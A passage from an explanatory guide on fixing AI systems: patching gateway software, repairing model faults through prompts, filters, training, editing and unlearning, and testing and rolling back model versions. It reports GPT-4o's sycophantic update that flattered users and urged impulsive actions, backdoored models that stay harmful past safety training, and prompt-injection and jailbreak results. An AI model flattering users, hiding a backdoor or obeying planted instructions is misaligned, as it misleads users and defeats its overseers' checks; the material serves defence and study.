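| The flaw is serious, but an attacker first needs an account or access to the firm's network | One week |
| Anything else | The next monthly update |

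If a gateway is open to the internet, the flaw belongs in the second row as soon as LiteLLM publishes its advisory, six days before the first known attack. The example firm's gateway accepts requests only from the chat application, so the flaw starts in the third row and moves to the first when Sysdig reports attacks on 27 April. The proxy in front of the gateway would not have stopped this attack, because the malicious key arrives with an ordinary request to a model. An intruder who took over the chat application, which holds only a limited key, could have used the flaw to get the provider keys.

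### The case against updating at once

On 24 March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM as if it were an ordinary release. SC Media reports that it collected whatever credentials it could find. Installing every new release immediately would have let the attackers in, while a firm that kept its old version would have been safe. According to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, the project stopped all releases for a week while outside investigators examined its code and its developers rebuilt the system that publishes new versions. Attackers published another malicious release in October. Hinton reports a similar problem with n8n in January, when attackers published add-ons that looked like genuine connections to other services, at least eight of which stole credentials.

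The program that installs updates can itself be a weakness. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national team for computer security incidents, reported that Ollama for Windows ran the updates it downloaded without checking that they were genuine. An attacker who controlled the network between the computer and Ollama's servers, for example on a hotel's Wi-Fi, could have replaced an update with another program. Hartmann found that the flaw remained in version 0.23.2 and advised users to turn off automatic downloads until it was fixed. The release notes list the fix in 0.23.3. For anyone still on an older version, it is safer to install 0.23.3 by hand from a trusted network, since the automatic update would use the unsafe mechanism.

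Genuine updates can also break systems. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) describes a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and elsewhere. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to its rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This supports the worry about hurried patching for only that outage, and the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected.

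A patch can also do damage that is harder to notice, as the LiteLLM fix of 19 April shows. LiteLLM's *v1.83.7-stable* warns that the release cut a set of measurements from 35 values to 18, so alerts that refer to the removed values may stop working. A firm that installed it in a hurry could have lost some of its alerts just as attackers began to look for unpatched gateways.

### Verified packages and short delays

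Checking that a package is genuine stops some of these attacks. LiteLLM's page in the Python package index lists a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, for each file of version 1.83.7. If the administrator puts the hash beside the pinned version, the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The page also records which publishing process uploaded the package. LiteLLM signs its container images too, and its *Verify Docker Image Signature* explains how to check the signature with cosign, a free tool. The guide recommends fetching the public key from a fixed point in the code's history, because an attacker who controlled the repository might replace a key stored under a version's name.

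These checks can't detect malicious code published through the developer's own process, because the attacker's package would have a valid hash and perhaps a valid signature. In October the attacker controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. A short delay before installing new releases works better against this kind of attack, since it gives other people time to notice. A one-day wait would have been enough for October's release, which was gone after two hours, but it would not help with malicious code that nobody found for a month.

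The delay should apply only to routine releases. A firm that waited seven days after every release would have installed LiteLLM's April fix on 26 April, the day attacks began. It should instead have stopped waiting when the advisory came out on 20 April. The same firm would have had Ollama's unlabelled fix in early March, long before it had any reason to think the fix urgent, so a week's delay adds little risk when the developer gives no warning.

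When attackers are already using a flaw, waiting to patch it is usually riskier than updating, because the attacks are already happening, while a malicious or faulty release is only a possibility. The firm can stay open without installing an untested release by changing a setting or a proxy rule to close the route to the flaw. This takes minutes and requires no new code from outside. The firm then has a few hours to check the package, read the release notes and try the assistant on a copy of the service.

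If the new version fails the test, the old one keeps running behind the block. The administrator should write down when the block went in and who will remove it, because people forget temporary blocks. A forgotten block can break a later version, and somebody may delete it without realising that the program still has the flaw.

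## Correcting a fault in the model itself

LiteLLM's developers fixed the April flaw by changing the code that looks up a caller's key, and an administrator could see which versions contained the change. But if the example firm's assistant obeys an instruction that a supplier has hidden in a contract, the fault is in the model's weights, and it can occur even when every program on the server is up to date.

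### Why there is no line to change

A model that runs on a single graphics card typically has several billion weights. Training adjusts them together in many small steps, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. Each answer depends on many weights that also affect many other answers, so changing the weights to correct one answer can alter others that nobody was checking.

Some faults are also hard to separate from the model's normal work. An assistant has to follow instructions in text, so developers can't stop it from following the wrong ones by removing that ability. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

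Four kinds of fault matter most here:

- The model obeys hostile instructions in a document or web page (prompt injection).
- It reveals training data, such as a salary from a personnel file, to someone who may not see it.
- It contains a backdoor. Somebody tampered with its training so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears in the request.
- It gives unsafe answers, such as help with a weapon, when a user disguises the request.

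The possible repairs differ greatly in speed. The times below are rough estimates, except that the figure for filters draws on a production system.

| Repair | Time | What it changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | Text sent with every request | Any customer |
| Input and output filters | Hours to days | A separate program around the model | Any customer or the provider |
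| Further training | Days to weeks | Many or all of the weights | Whoever controls the weights |
| Direct editing | Days to weeks, mostly for testing | Weights in a few layers | Whoever controls the weights |
| Unlearning | Days to weeks | Many or all of the weights | Whoever controls the weights |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | All the weights, from the beginning | Whoever has the training data and enough computers |

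The example firm rents three of its models. For those, it can change the prompt, add a filter or switch to another model, but any other fix has to come from the provider.

### Changing the system prompt

Within minutes, a developer can add a warning to the system prompt, which contains the application's instructions to the model. A 100-token warning would add 400,000 input tokens a day across the assistant's 4,000 daily requests, costing $1.60 a day at the price in the earlier example.

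*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of warning a model not to reveal private information. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, planted text in material that Gemini 2.0 would retrieve, to try to make the model send out a user's passport number through a calendar tool. An automated attack that kept rewording the planted text reached a 100% success rate when the model had no defences. With the warning placed after the retrieved text, the rate was 10.8%, even though the attack could adapt to the warning. A description of prompt injection placed before the retrieved text helped much less.

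The warning can also block legitimate work, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent at the user's request. 10.8% is an unusually good result for a defence under this kind of attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts, although the original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

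### Filters that learn from a few examples

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads requests, responses or both and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filters. Developers write rules for which content is harmful and which is allowed, and a language model generates training examples from them. To cover a new threat, the developers change the rules and generate more examples.

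Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a filter can learn from very few real attacks. They used six types of jailbreak against three models. For each type, they took one successful example and had another model attempt to write 1,000 similar ones. They then trained a filter on these and on harmless requests. Further attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and variants the filter had not been trained on succeeded 93.6% less often.

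Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the filter was trained only on the originals, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, so the experiment does not show how well the updated filter works against someone who keeps probing it.

There is now evidence from a commercial product too. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the filter sold by the security company Sangfor, where some of them work. When the filter misses a new kind of attack or a new harmful topic, staff confirm the problem and collect at least 30 examples. The rest is automatic:

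- Staff confirm the threat and prepare the examples: 2 hours
- Language models write about 4,000 training examples: 5 hours
- The system checks and selects them: 3 hours
- A filter with 1.7 billion weights trains on eight graphics processors: 6 hours

The total is 16 hours, or 24 when the filter needs an extra round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the other, an attack in less common languages, because the language models wrote poor training data in those languages.

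On requests to help people gamble, the original filter caught 43% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. The updated filter caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Ming and colleagues drew their test cases mainly from customers' real traffic, so these figures are more convincing than results on a standard test set.

The 16 hours start only once somebody has noticed the threat. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that adapted to new waves of attacks in a median of two training steps. When Ming and colleagues tested the filter on six new threats, its detector missed two of them because the harmful requests looked like ordinary text, so fast training could not help.

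### How well filters withstand determined attackers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to break several generations of Anthropic's filters. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

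| Filter | Attempts | High-risk holes | Holes per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and response | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, expensive one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses the model's own internal activity for its first check, so it needs 3.5% of the computing power of the oldest filter in the table. It refuses about one request in 2,000.

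The trend is encouraging, but the numbers of holes are small. At the oldest filter's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 holes on average. The chance of finding one or none would then be:

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) = 12%

So luck could explain the final version's better result, particularly as the testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The paid testers missed some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found universal attacks on the two-stage version, though these took great effort and automated tools.

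In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Those 18 days included a review with the government, so they do not measure how long the training took. However, the new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. An older model handles the requests it blocks.

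Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work.

A filter is a temporary fix because the model behind it has not changed. A forgotten application that calls the model directly gets unfiltered answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

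### Further training

Developers can instead train the model on cases it got wrong. A simple objective has two parts:

L(θ) = F(θ) + λ × D(θ, θ₀)

Here θ stands for the new weights and θ₀ for the old ones. F is the loss on the faulty cases, which is high when the model gives the correct response a low probability. D measures how much the new model's predictions on ordinary requests differ from the old model's. The number λ sets how heavily to penalise that difference, and training looks for the weights that minimise L.

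Suppose the model gives the correct response a probability of 0.1, for a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. A change to the weights would raise the probability to 0.9 and cut the loss to 0.11. With λ = 10:

- If D is 0.05, the total is 0.11 + 0.50 = 0.61, so the change is an improvement.
- If D is 0.30, the total is 0.11 + 3.00 = 3.11, which is worse than leaving the model alone.

The penalty covers only the ordinary requests that the developers included, so behaviour on other requests can drift without affecting the total. This is one way that further training causes regressions.

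Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 further to resist prompt injection. They generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the hostile text, and trained the model on the pairs. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues then ran new attacks designed for Gemini 2.5.

| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
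|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording (TAP) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| A model that learns to attack (Actor-Critic) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Strings of random tokens (Beam Search) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 47% reduction. Training almost stopped the random strings from working, but fluent text still worked, especially through the calendar tool. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model than 2.0, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Adding the warning to the prompt cut the worst figure from 94.6% to 6.2%.

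OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar repair to a product in use. After an automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent, OpenAI retrained the model to resist them and released the new version to all users. The company doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded before and after retraining. Like the NCSC, it doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

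### Backdoors and safety training

A backdoor is harder to train away because developers usually don't know the trigger. Without it, they have no examples of the faulty behaviour to train against, and the model behaves well on everything they try. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training.

*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) studies a newer form of safety training, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model's predictions guide its corrections. The researchers planted a backdoor in the teachers, which refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The students started without a backdoor, but after training they could refuse harmful requests more often and still give harmful answers when the trigger appeared.

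Here the safety training itself introduced the backdoor, so the experiment does not directly show whether training removes an existing one. It does show that a better score on ordinary safety tests is not evidence that a model is free of backdoors. Transferring the backdoor between models of different sizes appeared to need more poisoned training examples, so the risk depends on the pairing of teacher and student models. A firm that suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model should replace it with a copy from a source it trusts, rather than try to train the behaviour away.

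### Editing weights directly

Some faults concern a single fact, as when a model names a firm's former managing director as the current one. Researchers can look for the layers that most influence the answer and calculate a small change to them that makes the new name more likely. The calculation is quick and needs far less computing than training. This method suits facts much better than behaviour, since there is no single fact to replace when a model obeys hostile text.

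With older methods, damage to the model builds up over repeated edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports tests that made thousands of successive edits to Llama-3-8B. With the older methods, performance on most general language tasks fell sharply after 5,000 edits. In a separate test with 8,000 edits, two methods meant for repeated editing scored zero. HiEdit's method left most general abilities close to their original level after 10,000 edits and still performed well at 20,000.

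Performance can decline after far fewer edits when several concern the same subject. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the overall score of an edited Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. This score measures how well the model uses the edited facts when following instructions, so it cannot be compared with HiEdit's results on general tasks.

A layer's weights form a matrix that amplifies some patterns in its input far more than others. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the most amplified patterns and decline as successive edits gradually disturb them. Protecting those patterns preserved much of the model's ability over as many as 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes stability over repeated edits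 to a normalisation step that limits the size of successive changes and keeps them from interfering with each other. When the researchers removed this step, performance collapsed immediately.

According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), making edits together in a batch preserves a model's general abilities better than making them one at a time. An administrator should therefore keep the original weights and a list of corrections, and apply the whole list to the original weights whenever a correction is added. For the example firm, putting the correct name in the document index would be simpler. The benchmarks in these studies mostly test language skills and knowledge, so they would not show whether an edited model had become easier to jailbreak.

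### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a model forget part of its training data without retraining it from scratch. A common method reverses the first term of the training objective, so that training makes the unwanted text less likely, and keeps the penalty for changing other behaviour.

Unlearned knowledge often comes back with further training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) took the best model from each of several unlearning methods and trained it briefly on at most 128 examples. This reliably undid the unlearning within 16 training steps, sometimes in one. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), models that had unlearned hazardous biology regained nearly all of their earlier test performance after 200 training steps.

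*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training a model on separate, harmless data can restore text it had been made to forget, so a firm might undo a repair by teaching the model something unrelated. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that unlearning methods are vulnerable because they mostly change the dominant components of the model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

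Some of these tests may exaggerate the problem. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that training a model to check whether it retains information can teach it that information. The test in *BLADE* (2026) has this weakness. BLADE removed the material more thoroughly than other methods, but its results got worse after the model was retrained on that material. The same retraining would have taught the material to a model that had never seen it.

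A fairer test trains the model on some of the forgotten topics and asks it about the others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) ran this test on a model that had unlearned five topics through a method called JensUn, training it on two of them. The model correctly answered 5% of questions on the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Unlearning can therefore last much longer than the earlier results suggest, at least with this method and data. Completely retraining a model remains the benchmark. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method resisted relearning better than several others but not as well as retraining.

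An outsider who can only send requests to an endpoint cannot retrain the model. The risk that retraining will undo the unlearning is greater when the weights are public, when a provider lets customers train their own versions, or when the owner updates the model. In the last two cases, the provider still controls the weights and can repeat the unlearning afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* shows that this can take little compute, because its method can add the same change to the weights again.

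### Retraining without the bad data

The most thorough repair is to remove the offending documents and train a new model from the beginning. A standard estimate of the computing needed is six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Training the model, which is small by current standards, would take about 500,000 hours on a graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A thousand of these processors would take three weeks and, at $2 an hour each, cost $1 million. Sangfor's filter needs only 48 processor-hours for a basic update, so the company can train it afresh from its base model every time.

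The example firm can do something similar if it has trained an open-weight model on its own documents and the model reveals salaries. It can remove the personnel files from its training data and repeat only its own stage of the training, starting from the model it downloaded. This could take hours rather than weeks if the firm kept the original weights and the training data.

Retraining does not fix every fault. A model retrained without a particular document may learn the same fact from another one. It will also still receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so prompt injection remains possible. If nobody has found the documents that planted a backdoor, a new model trained on the same data may have it too. Retraining also replaces all of the model's behaviour at once, so the model's owner has to test the result as a new model.

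### Why a repair is hard to verify

After a repair, the owner tests the model and hopes to see no failures. Suppose it passes 1,000 independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3%

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or up to 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the owner would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

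Independence is also hard to achieve. If the 1,000 tests are rewordings of ten basic requests, the owner may learn little more from them than from ten tests, for which the upper bound is 26%.

The calculation applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that are unlike them. Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but new attacks aimed at Gemini 2.5 then succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. The first test alone would have led the team to greatly overestimate the model's security.

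Random testing is even less useful against a backdoor. A trigger made of three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, is one of 125 trillion possibilities. Testing a million random combinations would have less than a one in 100 million chance of finding it.

With ordinary code, a developer can often trace how input reaches a faulty query and confirm that the new version blocks every such route. Shi and colleagues note that comparable guarantees for learned models exist only for small models in simplified settings. The owner of a large model therefore needs to have the repair tested by people or programs that adapt their attacks to it. Even if these tests find no hole, one may still exist.

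### Whether filters and quick updates are enough

Many providers accept that they cannot make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argue that they don't need to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a layered strategy that aims to make each jailbreak either narrow in what it unlocks or very hard to find. Monitoring should then catch the ones that work. For this reason, Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, although it has lost some goodwill with customers over the policy.

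Layers help most when they fail on different requests. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% get past both, but the second filter adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a check of the model's internal activity and a separate filter made more independent errors than two separate filters did, and that combining the check with a filter worked better than using either alone.

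Fixing holes quickly also makes finding them less worthwhile for attackers. The one high-risk hole in Anthropic's final filter took 30 hours to find. If a provider noticed such an attack on the first day and closed the hole as quickly as Sangfor does, the attacker could use it for perhaps two days. OpenAI describes a similar cycle of finding and fixing weaknesses with the UK AI Security Institute before attackers were involved. The institute looked for ways round the company's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testing began again.

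Whether this is enough depends on how much harm one failure can do. Peng and colleagues think quick response works well when each failure does little damage and an attacker needs many of them, because the provider then has time to react. If a single answer could cause a disaster, the repair would come too late. Relatedly, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the rating if there is no quick way to stop an attack.

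The example firm is in the easier position because it has already narrowed its assistant's permissions and has a person check each letter before it goes out. If hidden text in a contract misleads the assistant, the firm can add a filter, report the case to the provider and wait for a better model.

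## Testing, releasing and withdrawing model versions

A better model may ignore the hidden text in the contract but get wrong some questions that the old model answered correctly. The example firm should find those questions before its staff do, and it needs to be able to restore the old model if it misses some. This also applies to smaller changes, such as a new filter or a reworded prompt.

### The release procedure

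1. **Record every part as one version.** An answer depends on the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tool definitions and settings such as the maximum length. It also depends on the program that searches the documents. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures which queries get worse when only that program changes. The administrator gives the whole combination one name, such as "assistant 14", and gives it a new name whenever any part changes.
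2. **Run the fixed tests.** Every version gets the same questions, each with a known correct result. For some of them, the correct result is a refusal or a particular tool call.
3. **Test the reported fault.** The administrator tries the contract that misled the old version, reworded copies of it, and new attacks aimed at the new version.
4. **Release to a small share of users.** Five of the 50 employees get the new version, and each stays on it for the whole trial.
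5. **Compare the two groups.** The administrator looks at complaints, refusals, tool calls, response times and cost.
6. **Widen or roll back.** If the results are good, the new version goes to half the staff and then to everyone. If not, the administrator switches back to the previous version. The firm should decide before the trial which results would stop the release.

The firm should keep its prompts and tests with its own code. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for storing customers' prompts and for its evaluation service, and told customers to move their prompts and evaluations elsewhere.

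A short trial can miss a rare fault. Five employees ask about 100 questions a day. If a new fault affects one question in 200, the chance that it appears at least once is:

- in one day: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%
- in five working days: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 92%

Somebody also has to notice the bad answer, so a week is a sensible minimum for this firm.

Rolling back to an earlier model version also restores that version's faults. If the firm added a filter to catch hidden instructions in contracts, it should keep the filter until a new model has passed the whole trial.

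### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong:

negative flip rate = cases that went from right to wrong / cases the old version got right

Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on 1,000 test cases. The results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
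|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new version repairs 50 cases and breaks 30, for a net gain of 20. The negative flip rate is 30 / 900 = 3.3%. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 3.0%, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to work out how many failures are new. The old version got 100 cases wrong and the new one got 80 wrong. Between 0 and 80 of the new version's errors could be on cases the old version got right.

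The table also helps to show whether the improvement is real. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 80 changed cases would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but a test with only 100 cases could easily have missed it.

The firm should also read each of the 30 failures. If 29 are clumsy summaries and one is a tool call that sends a contract to a stranger, the firm should not release the version, however good the average is.

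### How often updates break correct answers

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of small open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They measured the negative flip rate, which is how often the new version gets wrong what the old version got right. For the five main pairs of versions, it ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%, depending on the models and the test.

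The lowest rate is close to the one in the worked example. Qwen2.5 answered 1,196 school mathematics problems correctly, and Qwen3 got 31 of those wrong even though its overall accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher. One problem asked how much a teacher earns from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is what the teacher would earn if there were only one weekday.

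The same update was much worse at preserving correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Accuracy on 3,000 questions rose by 2.1 points, but 365 of the 1,245 answers that had been right (29.3%) became wrong. The update must therefore have corrected about 428 answers that had been wrong.

Lucky guesses probably explain part of this. A model that guesses gets some multiple-choice questions right, and its successor will often guess differently. On another test, where accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, the rates ranged from 29% to 47%. The highest rate of all came from a Mistral model that had solved only 449 of up to 5,000 competition problems. The firm should therefore expect fewer new failures on tasks its assistant already does well. The models in the study date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most nine billion weights, so the exact rates may not apply to current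 commercial models.

The effect of changing models also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document answers a search query. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A firm that changes its model should therefore also test new prompt wordings rather than assume the old one is still the best.

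Rolling back to an older model can also introduce errors. In the same experiments, updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of correct judgements, while returning from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8%. People who rely on the new version's strengths will notice a rollback.

Some apparent flips are only noise, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Sheng and Lu avoided this by always taking the most probable next token. The firm can't do the same with the newest Claude models because, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, they reject attempts to change temperature, the setting for randomness. Instead, the administrator can run the old version twice. If 12 of its 900 correct answers are wrong the second time, perhaps 12 of the 30 flips would have happened without any update.

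### Reducing negative flips

Developers can train a new model to make fewer errors on questions the old model answered correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises two common methods. In distillation, the new model also learns to imitate the old one's predictions. In an ensemble, several models answer together. One version of distillation starts with a fixed limit on the rate of these new errors, called the negative flip rate, and then replaces the limit with a penalty in the training objective. Only those who control the model's weights can use these methods.

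A firm that can run both versions can also send the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. In the best case, a coding test, the old model corrected 5 of 17 negative flips and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. But they chose the warning signal after seeing the results, and it worked less well elsewhere. On the school mathematics problems, a similar signal caught 27% of the flips for one pair of Qwen models, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points because the old model got wrong some questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

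Many of the warning signals also need internal probabilities that commercial providers don't supply. The example firm would find it simpler to keep the old version for one kind of task, such as drafting letters, if tests show the new one is worse at it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI took most of these steps before releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and still had to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

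OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before the release. The company ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and safety tests that mostly covered malicious users. Experts also talked with the model. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which gives some people the new version and others the old one.

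OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the experts' impressions and later called that the wrong decision.

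The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model too agreeable. The A/B test also used these ratings to measure success, which may have hidden the fault. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well on a test of whether users are pleased, so a trial needs at least one measure that was not used in training.

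OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that combining them caused the problem. The firm should therefore test its prompt, filters and model together.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
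| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI finished the rollback about five days after the release began. It changed the prompt first because that was quick, and the change reduced much of the harm while the company restored the old version. The rollback itself took a full day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

A slower release might have helped more than a faster rollback. OpenAI expanded the release from the first users to everyone in about a day, then needed two more days of monitoring to recognise the fault. If it had kept the new version to 5% of users over that weekend, about 25 million people would have had it instead of 500 million, and their use would still have provided plenty of evidence.

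OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if A/B test results look good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

### When a provider changes the model for everyone

As the GPT-4o case shows, the main advantage of a hosted model is that its provider can replace it for all users in a day. Nobody can do that for the n8n servers that were four months behind on updates. But the provider can also introduce a fault for everyone just as quickly, and customers may not know that anything has changed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name, and it admits that it did not announce the April update properly.

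Developers who call a model from their own programs can usually pin the version by giving an exact name, such as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. Google also offers names such as `gemini-flash-latest`, which it points at newer models as they come out. Names like this suit experiments, but not services that have already been tested.

Requesting a model by its exact name does not guarantee that the same model will answer. According to Google's changelog, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have automatically gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Google announced the change that day, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists more cases. For example, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Google announced that change on 2 November, after saying in September that it would keep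 serving the 2.5 models "until further notice".

Rerouting keeps applications running at a firm that missed the announcement, but the firm then uses a model it has never tested, perhaps at a different price. The replacements for the 2.5 models also handle tool calls differently, so an agent might stop working properly. Without rerouting, requests would fail, which would at least alert the administrator.

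The filters can change too. A customer who had pinned Fable 5 would still have got the stricter filter that Anthropic trained for it in June 2026. The firm should therefore repeat its fixed tests every week, even if it has changed nothing. With 1,000 questions, this costs $120, the same as an ordinary day's use. The firm should also log any model name that the provider returns with each answer.

### Pinned versions and retirement

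A firm that pins a model version keeps that version's known faults as well as its known behaviour. If the provider trains the next version to resist prompt injection, the pinned version remains as vulnerable as before. The provider can still put a filter in front of it, but otherwise the fault lasts until the firm switches to a newer version or the provider retires the pinned one.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens afterwards |
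|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | The model stops accepting requests |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | From the same day to about a month in recent reroutings | A newer model often answers instead |

OpenAI's general minimum notice for withdrawing a model is six months, but it can shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which stop on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's list does not include a reason for the shorter notice.

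A model's retirement date can vary by platform. Anthropic's dates apply to the services it operates, while Amazon and Google set their own for Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* gave 1 May as the planned date for withdrawing Claude Opus 4 from that company's data platform, six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. Google Cloud typically returns an error for a retired Gemini model, rather than rerouting the request as Google's other service does.

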